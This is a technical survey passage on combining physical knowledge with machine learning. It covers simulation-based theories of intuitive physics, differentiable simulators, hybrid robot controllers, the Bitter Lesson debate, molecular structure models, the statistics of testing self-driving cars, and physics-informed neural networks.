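Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so the later experiments are a harder test. With the same noise, the model predicted the direction of fall to within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of towers. It also did well when some blocks were ten times heavier than others, and when people judged which colour of block would fall off a table after a bump. For these tasks, however, the researchers had to set the mass ratio or the strength of the bump. Rules based on visible features, such as the height of a tower, predicted people's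 answers less well in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in the answers that each judgment draws on about three to seven simulations.

The shortcuts in game engines may also explain some common mistakes people make about how objects move. A roly-poly toy stands up again when tipped because its weight sits at the bottom, and this surprises people. Ullman and colleagues point out that an engine makes the same mistake if it models the toy as a simple shape of uniform density.

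Davis and colleagues object that the theory is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because people can reason about situations that they could not simulate, or that would be wasteful to simulate. Smith and others had people watch a ball bounce around a table and say which of two targets it would reach first. When the layout made one answer inevitable, people gave it much earlier than a simulation model predicted, probably because they had noticed that the ball had no other route. The theory is too strong because people make large, systematic errors that it doesn't explain. Many people draw an absurd path when asked where a pendulum bob will go after someone cuts the string, but they do much better when asked to place a bucket to catch the bob. Davis and colleagues argue that a single mental engine should give the same answer in both tasks.

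Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, reports no strong consensus in this debate and describes several recent theories in which people switch between simulation and quick rules of thumb. The 2017 paper also leaves open whether infants are born with a mental physics engine or learn one, so the psychology can't settle whether engineers should build one in. It does give some support to the narrower claim that a few rough runs of one general simulator can answer many different questions about a scene, without separate training for each.

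### Inferring the scene, then simulating it

A machine can work the way this theory describes. A perception system turns an image into a list of objects and their properties, and the physics engine simulates what happens next. If the prediction is wrong, the machine adjusts the properties and runs the simulation again.

For example, suppose a camera records a block that starts sliding at 2 metres per second and stops after 0.5 metres. The video doesn't show the coefficient of friction, but the system can estimate it by running the engine with different values. With a coefficient of 0.3 the simulated block slides 0.68 metres, and with 0.5 it slides 0.41 metres. A coefficient of 0.41 gives the right distance. The engine can then predict that the same block will slide about 1.1 metres if it starts at 3 metres per second. A network trained only on blocks that started at 2 metres per second would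 have no data about this case.

This design is also easy to check, because a person can read the list of objects and see whether one is missing or has the wrong weight. But the prediction can only be as good as the list. In a delicately balanced tower, misplacing one block by a centimetre can change the answer. Someone must also have written an engine that covers the situation. Davis and colleagues note that ready-made engines cover only narrow environments, and they give cutting as an example of something hard to model. Yet most people know what each of the dozen or so kinds of cutting tool in an ordinary household does.

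### Differentiating through the simulator

Trying values one at a time is slow when there are many unknowns. A differentiable simulator also calculates how the outcome would change if each input changed slightly. If the engine computes the next state as s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), where a_t is the action at time t, then the chain rule carries a loss L back through one step, as *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out:

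∂L/∂s_t = (∂L/∂s_{t+1}) (∂F/∂s_t) and ∂L/∂a_t = (∂L/∂s_{t+1}) (∂F/∂a_t).

Repeating this from the last step to the first gives the effect of every action on the final result. The same method can also estimate unknown properties. In the sliding example, a friction coefficient of 0.3 makes the block go 0.18 metres too far, and at that value the distance falls by about 2.27 metres per unit of friction. Dividing 0.18 by 2.27 gives a correction of about 0.08, which raises the coefficient to 0.38. A second correction brings it to 0.41.

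Roboticists use these slopes mainly to train policies, the networks that choose a robot's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the simulator as a black box. It varies the actions at random and favours those that score well, which takes many trials. Exact slopes can reduce that number, but *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) showed that the slopes can be misleading when objects collide.

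The simplest case in which a simulator's slopes mislead is a score that jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall and scores 1 if the ball clears it. Each throw has a random error in height with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the robot aims 10 centimetres too low, 16% of its throws clear the wall, and aiming one centimetre higher raises this to 18%, so it should aim higher. On almost any single throw, however, a tiny change of aim doesn't affect whether the ball clears the wall, so the simulator calculates a slope of zero every time. The average slope is therefore also zero, and it looks reliable because the individual slopes never vary. Black-box methods avoid this error because they compare the scores of throws at different heights.

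Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps, for instance in their models of friction. Suh and colleagues show that the problem can remain even then. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of a millimetre, only about one throw in 4,000 lands on the ramp. In a batch of 1,000 throws there is a 78% chance that none does, in which case the estimated slope is again exactly zero. A wider ramp gives more useful slopes but less realistic contact. They propose mixing the two methods, so that training relies on exact slopes where motion is smooth and on black-box estimates near collisions. The mix needs a separate check on accuracy, because a rule that preferred the less variable estimate would choose the wrong one in this example.

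### Learning only the residual

An engineer can also leave the equations as they are and train a network to predict their error, called the residual. *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song et al., 2019) applies this method to a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. The built-in physics is only the textbook projectile formula, which ignores air resistance and treats the object as a point.

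For a throw at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from, the formula gives a range of v²/g. At 10 metres per second, that is 100/9.8, or 10.2 metres. Suppose the object actually lands at 9.4 metres. The simplest hybrid model would learn to add −0.8 metres to the formula's answer. TossingBot corrects the release speed instead, since that is what the robot controls. According to the formula, a range of 9.4 metres needs only 9.6 metres per second. The robot used 10, so the network learns to add 0.4 for this kind of object and grip. The next time the target is 10.2 metres away, the robot throws at 10.4 metres per second. If the object always covers 92% of the ideal distance, it lands within about 4 centimetres of the target. Even a throw that misses is a useful training example, because it shows the speed needed to reach the place where the object landed.

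Zeng and colleagues trained each version on 15,000 attempts. The table shows the percentage of throws that landed in the right box.

| Method | Simulation, familiar objects | Simulation, new objects | Real robot, familiar objects | Real robot, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 82.6 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
| Network alone, first trained to copy the formula | 56.2 | 35.0 | 54.2 | 52.0 |
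| Formula plus learned correction | 88.6 | 66.5 | 84.7 | 82.3 |

On the real robot, the hybrid did far better than either of its parts. Fifteen untrained people who tried the same task with new objects averaged 80.1%. The results for the network alone show what it could learn from 15,000 attempts, and more data might have narrowed the gap. The method also has a weakness that the table can't show. Nothing in a plain sum of a formula and a network keeps the correction small when the camera sees something very unfamiliar. (NeuralGCM, a weather model, combines a solver for known equations with learned terms in a similar spirit.)

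### Ending with a small motion model

Sometimes an engineer needs only a small part of a physics engine. A self-driving car has to predict where nearby vehicles will go, and a network that outputs a list of future positions can easily produce a path that no car could follow, such as a sudden sideways slide. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by combining the network with a model of how vehicles move.

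In a typical model of this kind, the network predicts acceleration and steering, and simple equations turn these into positions. Suppose a car's minimum turning radius is 5 metres. At 5 metres per second, it travels half a metre in a tenth of a second, so its heading can change by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If the software limits the steering accordingly as a hard constraint, no predicted path will turn more tightly than the car can, whatever the network has learned. Cui and colleagues reported that their version also predicted real traffic better than the best existing methods.

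The constraint rules out impossible paths but doesn't determine which possible path the car will take, so the model can still predict a left turn when the driver goes right. A car on ice can also slide sideways, and a model that can't predict this will be wrong just when a warning would be most useful.

### A learned controller with a stability proof

A controller that includes a neural network can sometimes come with a mathematical guarantee. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built one for a drone. They started from the standard equation of motion,

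M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = u + f,

where q is the drone's position, M its inertia, C a term for rotational effects, g gravity and u the force that the controller commands. Everything on the left is known physics. The unknown part is f, the force of the air, which they approximated as φ(q, q̇)a. The network φ describes how air forces depend on the drone's own motion in any wind, and a is a short list of coefficients for the current wind. They trained φ in advance on just 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds. During a flight only the coefficients change, and the controller updates them 50 times a second.

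The commanded force combines the known physics, the network's estimate of the air force and a feedback term that pushes the drone back towards its path, a little like a spring. If the feedback pulls with 20 newtons per metre and the wind pushes 1 newton harder than the controller has allowed for, the drone settles 5 centimetres off its path. If the network predicts 0.8 of that newton, the error shrinks to 1 centimetre.

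The theorem makes this idea precise. The position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value over time of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖).

Here d is the part of the air force that the network can't represent, ε is measurement noise, ȧ is how fast the wind coefficients change, λ is a controller setting and the Cs are constants. The proof assumes that the equation of motion holds, the noise is bounded and the planned path has no sudden jumps. It puts no limit on d, so a drone with a badly trained network would still be stable, but it might fly far from its path. The proof also implicitly assumes that the motors can deliver the commanded force, and O'Connell and colleagues say that control near the motors' limits needs more research.

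The test drone flew a figure-of-eight course in a wind tunnel, and the table gives its average position error in centimetres. INDI and L1 are adaptive controllers that estimate the air force directly, without a learned model.

| Controller | No wind | 15.1 km/h | 30.6 km/h | 43.6 km/h | Varying, 22 to 39 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
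| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The training flights used wind of no more than 22 km/h, so the last three columns test the controller outside its training data. Neural-Fly was the most accurate at every wind speed, but in the strongest wind its error was three times as large as in still air and only 14% below INDI's. The proof also holds in that wind, with a larger value of d. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 17 km/h, Neural-Fly's average error was 7.5 centimetres.

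### Training ground or working part

An engine can help train a robot's control policy, which can then choose actions without the engine. Recent work on differentiable simulation mostly uses engines this way. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses the simulator's gradients to speed up reinforcement learning. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) trains policies for a simulated robot arm on Newton, an engine that runs on graphics processors.

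The engine's mistakes then carry over to the policy. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and actual behaviour the reality gap, and Davis and colleagues report that it is often very large despite the robotics industry's enormous investment in simulators. TossingBot gives a rough idea of the gap: with familiar objects, the formula alone succeeded in 82.6% of simulated throws but only 61.3% of real ones. The simulator left out air resistance and only approximated friction, but the real objects were also more varied, which may explain part of the drop.

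A common remedy is to vary friction, mass and other properties at random during training, so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. O'Connell and colleagues cite a four-legged robot trained this way that walks reliably over difficult natural terrain. They also point out that such training aims for good average performance over many conditions but gives up some precision in any one of them.

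Some deployed controllers run explicit physics, usually in a much smaller form than a full engine. Neural-Fly calculates its equation of motion on a cheap onboard computer throughout the flight. Some of the most accurate drone controllers before it used model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next moments of flight and picks the commands that give the best result. These equations describe one rigid body in the air, but a robot hand turning over a screwdriver makes and breaks many contacts every second. An onboard model for that task has the same difficulties with contact as engines used in training.

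## The case for learning everything from data

Each method described so far requires knowing the right equation or symmetry before training starts. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Richard Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods with enough computing power eventually outperform methods that build in such knowledge.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton begins with the falling price of computation, which makes far more computing power available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

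His next premise is that built-in knowledge helps a system at first but limits it later, partly because it makes the method more complicated and less able to use extra computation. Suppose a hand-built system gets 20% of its answers wrong and can never get below 15%. A general system starts at 40%, but its error falls by a quarter each time computing power doubles. If a doubling takes two years, the general system's error is 22.5% after four years, which is still worse than the hand-built system's. After eight years it is 12.7%, lower than the hand-built system can ever reach.

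Sutton supports this with examples from the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of moves, while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once designed features such as edge detectors by hand, and later replaced them with learned ones.

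He concludes that programmers should build in only general methods for finding structure, mainly search and learning. The things he would leave out include space, objects and symmetries, which Bronstein and colleagues recommend building in.

### How far the history supports him

Chess and Go support a narrower conclusion than Sutton's. A program can search through future moves only if it knows what each move does, and the programmers supplied the exact rules. The rules of chess have the same role in the search as a physics engine has in a robot's planning. What lost was human advice about strategy, which is a rough summary of experience and often wrong. A conservation law is more like a rule of the game. (MuZero, a later program from DeepMind, did learn its own model of how games unfold and still played at the highest level, although it was told which moves were legal in the current position.)

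Games also have an advantage that most sciences lack, because a program can use computing power to generate new training data by playing against itself. Protein researchers, for example, can't get more measurements of real proteins just by adding computing power.

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked its vision example in *A Better Lesson*. Convolutional networks were deep learning's great success in vision, and people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that having a network learn this too would make training many times more expensive. Sutton had conceded in the essay that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

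Brooks objects more broadly that end-to-end learning only moves the human work elsewhere. He cites a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red, but the colour of a pixel depends on the lighting in a complicated way. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach the network about colour. Brooks argues that this builds in knowledge just as much as adding a colour-processing stage would.

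Labelling examples is still work, but it requires different knowledge from writing rules. Someone can label a stop sign correctly in any light without being able to write down how they recognised it. People can therefore label data in the many cases where nobody can state the rule.

Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper. He reported that some computer architects thought the time for a chip's computing power to double was lengthening from one year to twenty. But companies have kept training larger models by buying more chips, so the trend Sutton relied on has continued. Few university departments can afford to do the same. Running the model also takes power, which is a further problem for small robots. Brooks estimated that a self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain.

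*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2021) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches. Its attention layers can compare any patch with any other, even in the first layer, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. Convolutional networks did slightly better when both kinds of network were trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but vision transformers did better with about 300 million.

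Later work complicates this apparent example of the crossover that Sutton predicted. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues reported that convolutional networks did about as well as vision transformers when both had similar computing power and a huge dataset, so convolution had not reached a ceiling. The vision transformer also has some built-in structure, because it processes every patch with the same weights and treats the pixels within a patch as belonging together.

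### Hardware, optimisation and missing equations

A more immediate reason engineers prefer plain networks is speed. Graphics processors work fastest when they multiply large matrices. An equivariant layer has to separate numbers that rotate with the object from those that don't and combine them by fixed rules, which often requires many small operations. When Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one, training took about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of input in the standard model and about 61 in the equivariant one. Even models with the same total number of operations could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, because they did not always fully use the hardware.

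Part of this cost comes from current software, which engineers can improve, and part comes from the chips. Brooks warned in 2019 that special-purpose chips would lock in particular network structures, and an architecture that suits existing chips does have an advantage unrelated to physics. An engineer with a fixed budget this year bears the cost whatever its source.

Constraints can also make training harder. Suppose the correct answer is y = x, and a model y = ax has to preserve lengths, so a can only be 1 or −1. If training starts at −1, it can't reach 1 in small steps, because every value in between breaks the rule. An unconstrained model can pass through zero and reach 1. The same problem occurs in three dimensions, where rotations and mirror reflections both preserve lengths, but a rotation can't change gradually into a reflection without breaking the rule.

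The evidence from real networks is weaker. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models which learn symmetries from data are easier to optimise, but it relies on an earlier comparison of transformers with convolutional networks, which differ in many ways besides built-in symmetry. Gruver and colleagues suspected a similar optimisation problem when Hamiltonian networks did badly on some systems, but did not establish it.

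The strongest practical argument is that most tasks have no known equations. Nobody can write down equations for recognizing a cat in a photograph or predicting when a pedestrian will step into the road. Even in chemistry, hand-written rules can fail on unusual cases. When Wang and colleagues ran an earlier program, Torsional Diffusion, on 102 large molecules, it produced nothing for 25 of them because it depended on a rule-based tool that could not work out their local structure.

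### Generating the shapes of molecules

Torsional Diffusion and competing models predict conformers, the stable three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take without changing its bonds. A drug molecule's shape affects whether it binds to its target. Torsional Diffusion takes bond lengths and angles from a rule-based tool and learns only how far to twist the molecule around each bond that can rotate.

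Wang and colleagues removed both this chemistry and the built-in rotation symmetry. Their model, Molecular Conformer Fields (MCF), is a diffusion model that works directly on the atoms' coordinates. During training, they add random noise to the coordinates and the network learns to remove it. To generate a conformer, the network starts from random positions and removes noise step by step.

Hassan, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) responded in *ET-Flow* with a much smaller model that restored the symmetry. In *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers*, Frank, Ripken and colleagues (2025) introduced DiTMC, a model with several versions that build in different amounts of symmetry. The table shows how all these models performed on drug-like molecules. Recall is the average percentage of known conformers that the model matched to within 0.75 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth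 of a metre). Precision is the average percentage of generated conformers that matched a known one.

| Model | Rotation symmetry built in? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torsional Diffusion, 1.6 million parameters | Yes | 72.7 | 55.2 |
| MCF, 13 million parameters | No | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| MCF, 242 million parameters | No | 84.7 | 66.8 |
| ET-Flow, 8.3 million parameters | Yes | 79.6 | 75.2 |
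| DiTMC, large plain version | No | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| DiTMC, large equivariant version | Yes | 80.8 | 76.4 |

MCF improved as it grew, as Sutton would expect, and Wang and colleagues suggested that the field might be learning its own "bitter lesson". But a year later, ET-Flow had much better precision with about one twenty-ninth of the parameters, although it found fewer of the known shapes. Its symmetry may not be the main reason for the better precision, because ET-Flow also starts with bonded atoms close together and uses a newer training method.

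Frank and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because their two versions share most of their design. The plain version had slightly better precision and the equivariant one slightly better recall. On smaller molecules, the equivariant version matched the known shapes more closely, with a median error of 0.021 ångströms against 0.030. But it took about 3.5 times as long to train and three times as long to generate conformers. Even the smaller equivariant model needed more computation per training step than the large plain one. With the same computing budget, an engineer can therefore choose between an equivariant model and a plain one that is larger or trained for longer.

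Wang and colleagues also tested how their network managed without built-in symmetry. They gave each training molecule a random orientation, kept it fixed throughout training, and left the test molecules unchanged. Performance got worse. The original dataset apparently stores its molecules in consistent orientations, and the network had been relying on this. When they instead gave each molecule a new random orientation in every round of training, recall fell only slightly, and a larger network recovered most of the loss. Scale therefore largely made up for the missing symmetry, but some of the original result depended on the consistent orientations in the data.

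These plain models still contain a good deal of structure. MCF receives the molecule's atoms and bonds as input, so it doesn't have to discover which atoms are connected. *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment* (2025) describes a generator whose network has only one built-in bias, that the numbering of the atoms doesn't matter. But the system first learns to rotate the molecules into a common alignment, which makes the generator's task much easier. *A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation* (2025) adds a separate step that corrects a molecule's handedness, which reduces the plain model's shortfall in precision.

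### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them, is the most prominent scientific system to drop built-in symmetry. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, represented each amino acid as a rigid frame with a position and an orientation, and described the side chains by their angles. An equivariant module assembled these pieces. The training loss included carefully tuned penalties for chemically impossible structures.

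In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion network that works on raw atomic coordinates, and trained it on randomly rotated structures. They had noticed that removing most of the old module's complexity made only a modest difference to accuracy. They also wanted one system for proteins, DNA, RNA, drugs and ions, and frames designed for amino acids don't suit arbitrary molecules. Diffusion also made the penalties for chemically implausible structures unnecessary, because the network learns local details such as bond lengths by removing small amounts of noise, and overall shape by removing large amounts.

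AlphaFold 3 was substantially more accurate than specialised tools in nearly every category, and more accurate than the earlier AlphaFold on single proteins. A leading model therefore doesn't need equivariance, though removing it may not be what improved accuracy, because many other parts changed at the same time. AlphaFold 3's predictions still contain some physical errors, such as overlapping atoms.

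Abramson and colleagues also kept much of the earlier design. The largest part of the network still builds a table with an entry for every pair of components, such as two amino acids. The table describes how the components relate to each other, so most of the network doesn't have to handle the orientation of the whole molecule.

Some knowledge from the older system came back through the training data. The diffusion network tended to produce neat structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. To discourage this, the team added to the training data structures predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2, which represents such regions as long loose loops. Brooks's point about moving the work elsewhere applies here. Limited data was also a problem. Some of the model's abilities peaked early in training and then declined, most likely because it overfitted to too few examples, and more computation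 alone would not have fixed that.

### Automated driving

Driving is a harder test of trust because a model can be right almost all the time and still be too dangerous to use. An end-to-end system learns to turn camera and radar signals directly into steering and acceleration. A modular system divides the task into steps that people can name, such as finding the lanes, detecting other vehicles and deciding whether to slow down.

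Some models reach an answer through a series of steps, each using the results of the previous ones, and recent theory gives one reason to train them on the intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data include every step, the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the number of steps. If the data include only the final answer, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a process of 100 steps may need roughly 100 times as many. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers can also require an impractical amount of computation, even when each step is easy to learn.

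These are worst cases, and the opposite can happen. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a process in which a single step is hard to learn but two steps in a row always give the same answer, so a learner that needs only that answer requires no examples. Driving is somewhat similar. A car doesn't need to know the make of the vehicle ahead to stop for it, so a module that must classify every vehicle may be solving a harder problem than driving requires.

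Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both at the driving-technology company Mobileye, made the best-known argument against end-to-end driving in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They focused on testing. Suppose a car may have at most one serious failure in 10 million hours. A system that fails twice as often still runs for 5 million hours between failures on average, or about 570 years of continuous driving. A much shorter test can't distinguish it from one that meets the limit. If engineers retrain the network, they have a new system and in principle must restart the test.

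Modules can reduce the amount of testing if an accident requires several of them to fail together. For example, a crash might happen only if the camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If a component has no failures in m independent tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ its failure rate p satisfies

p ≤ 4 ln(1/δ) / m.

With δ at 0.05, 10 million tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 1.2 in a million on the failure rate of a system tested as a whole. Suppose instead that an accident requires three events, and none of the three occurs in any of the 10 million tests. If the events are nearly independent, so that earlier ones raise the probability of the next by at most 10%, the upper bound on the probability of all three happening together is about 6 in a billion billion.

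This gain depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail nearly independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend it by pointing out that a vehicle in a dangerous position is usually close and therefore easy to see, and that rare types of vehicle appear more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. But an overturned lorry lying across the lane is both unusual and directly ahead. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million. If they fail independently, both miss the same vehicle once in a trillion. If the camera also misses one in ten of the vehicles the radar misses, both miss the same vehicle once in 10 million, which is 100,000 times as often.

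Testing the assumption directly would take more data than the assumption saves. To check that the camera misses only one in a million of the vehicles that the radar misses, engineers would need about a million radar misses. At one radar miss per million vehicles, that means about a trillion vehicles. The argument also relies on accidents being negligibly rare when every module is working properly. These include accidents caused by a burst tyre and accidents in any situation for which nobody thought to build a module.

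However, the calculation doesn't require the main driving system to be modular. A developer could train that system end to end and add a separate emergency brake that relies on radar and a simple rule about distance. Engineers could test the brake by itself, and an accident that the brake could prevent would then happen only if both systems failed. The benefit would again depend on how often they fail together, and the brake would have to avoid braking needlessly, since a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

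## The middle position: penalties, augmentation and corrections after training

Supporters of the middle position would build in a physical law only if a model can't easily learn it from data, and would use softer methods, such as penalties and data augmentation, for the rest. Similarly, an emergency brake added to an end-to-end driving system enforces one rule and leaves everything else to training. Whether this approach works for physical laws depends on how hard each law is to learn.

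### What data can teach cheaply

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a model of atoms would have to train on to learn each symmetry by data augmentation. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms, so neighbouring copies should be about that far apart.

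| Property | Copies needed | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 | 100 steps in each of three directions, or 100³ |
| Renumbering of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² | Every possible order |
| Rotations | About 20,000 | A sphere of radius 4 ångströms has an area of 201 square ångströms, divided into patches of 0.01 |
| Inversion through a point | 2 | The original and its inverted copy |
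| Conservation of energy | No practical augmentation | See below |

A molecule outside a repeating cell can be shifted in infinitely many ways, but a network that uses only the relative positions of nearby atoms gives the same result for every shift. Adding up the contributions of an atom's neighbours likewise makes their numbering irrelevant. Both methods require almost no extra computation, so nearly all modern interatomic potentials build in both properties, and the disagreement is about rotations and energy.

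The figure for rotations is probably too low, because it counts only the directions in which the furthest relevant atom can lie, and the structure can also spin around each direction. At 4 ångströms from the axis, a full turn covers about 25 ångströms, or 250 steps, so a complete count would be about 5 million copies. That is more than for shifts, yet networks learn rotations well in practice, partly because, as Bigi and colleagues mention, a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The estimates are good enough to distinguish 2 from 30!, but too rough to settle closer cases.

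Augmentation needs a transformed input with a known answer, which conservation of energy does not supply. If a molecule rotates, its forces rotate with it, so an engineer can write down the correct forces for the rotated copy. Conservation instead constrains how the forces change when atoms move. If moving atom A slightly along x changes the force on atom B along y, then moving B slightly along y must change the force on A along x by the same amount. The ball on the table in the earlier example breaks this rule because moving it along x changes the force along y by +ε per unit of distance, while moving it along y changes the force along x by −ε.

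The table of all these rates of change is called the Jacobian, and the forces are conservative if it is symmetric. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, so the Jacobian has 90 × 89 = 8,010 entries off the diagonal. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, report this as the number of constraints, though each constraint sets two entries equal, so only 4,005 are distinct. Training could penalise any asymmetry, but they note that computing the whole Jacobian without approximations takes one extra evaluation per coordinate. That is 90 extra evaluations for every 30-atom example.

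### Physics-informed neural networks

Penalties are more practical when the law is an equation that the output itself must satisfy. A physics-informed neural network learns the solution of a differential equation this way. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the method on several equations with known solutions. One of the simplest was

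∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which describes a pattern u that moves along x at speed β without changing shape, like a patch of dye in a steady current. They used a loop of length 2π and the starting pattern sin x, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt).

The network takes a position and a time and outputs its estimate û. Software differentiates this output, and the training loss is

mean of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ × mean of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + mean of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))².

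The part multiplied by λ measures how badly the output violates the equation at randomly chosen points. The other parts compare the output with the starting pattern and make the two ends of the loop match. Training needs no measurements of u at later times, which is the method's main attraction.

The network found good solutions when β was small. For β above 10, its relative error reached almost 100%, which is also the error of a network that outputs zero everywhere. Krishnapriyan and colleagues averaged over at least ten random starting points and tried many learning rates, so an unlucky starting point or a poorly chosen learning rate does not explain the failure. On an equation that combines diffusion with a chemical reaction, the error reached 93%.

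A small calculation with β = 30 and λ = 1 suggests why a large β causes trouble. An output of zero everywhere satisfies the equation but misses the starting pattern, for a loss of 0.5. A wave that moves at a speed of 29 instead of the correct 30 has the same loss. A wave that has the right starting pattern but stands still has a loss of 450. Starting from this stationary wave, training can remove almost all of the loss by flattening the wave, without finding the correct speed.

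Krishnapriyan and colleagues also blamed training. When they mapped how the loss changes around the trained solution, the surface was smooth for small β and became rugged as β grew. Reducing λ made the surface smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation. The same architecture did much better with a different training schedule, so the network was large enough. One schedule starts with a small β and gradually raises it to its real value. Another trains the network on one short period of time before moving to the next. These changes reduced the error by a factor of up to 10 to 100. As its title indicates, *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting instead.

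Even when training succeeds, the penalty does not guarantee that the model obeys the physical constraint. A low loss means the violation was small on average at the points sampled during training, but it does not limit the violation elsewhere.

### Learned solvers and weak baselines

A network that solves a known equation should also be compared with ordinary numerical solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, cite earlier findings that physics-informed networks are orders of magnitude slower than standard methods at computing a solution from known starting conditions. The networks have had some success with inverse problems, such as inferring an unknown coefficient from measurements, but they do not appear to outperform grid-based methods on these problems either.

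McGreivy and Hakim considered this so well established that they left physics-informed networks out of their audit, which covered other machine-learning methods for the equations of fluids and related problems. Of 82 papers that compared speed with a standard solver, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. In 60 of those 76 (79%), the comparison used a weak baseline.

One common mistake was to compare a fast but less accurate network with a slow, highly accurate solver. In a typical two-dimensional simulation, using an eighth of the resolution in each direction and time steps eight times as long reduces a solver's work by a factor of 8³, or 512, so a speedup of about 500 times can come from lower accuracy alone. The other mistake was to choose an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed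 the network in seven.

Their judgments about which solvers are efficient depend partly on their expertise, although they passed a paper when they were unsure. The result also matters for trust, because if a learned solver is no faster, there is little reason to use it, with its less predictable errors, instead of a method that numerical analysts have studied for decades.

### Penalising broken symmetry

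A symmetry penalty needs no differential equation. It only compares the model's outputs for an input and a transformed copy. Hebbar, Madula and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tried this on a task from particle physics, in which a network decides whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. Special relativity implies that the answer should not depend on how fast an observer is moving. Hebbar and colleagues therefore added the term

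λ × mean of |f(g·x) − f(x)|²

to the loss, where g is a random change in the observer's velocity. A second version penalises the model's slope in the directions of very small changes.

The recorded data don't respect the symmetry exactly, because the detector misses particles below a certain energy and the particle beams have a fixed direction. This is a physical reason to prefer a soft constraint. In a toy problem with a slightly broken symmetry, a modest penalty still improved accuracy.

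On the top-quark task, the penalties made the outputs less dependent on the observer's velocity, while accuracy on ordinary test data stayed at about 89%. PELICAN, a network with the symmetry built in, had the same accuracy. The penalties doubled the time per training step from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds but left prediction time unchanged at 0.005 seconds. PELICAN took 0.4 seconds per training step and 0.2 seconds per prediction step.

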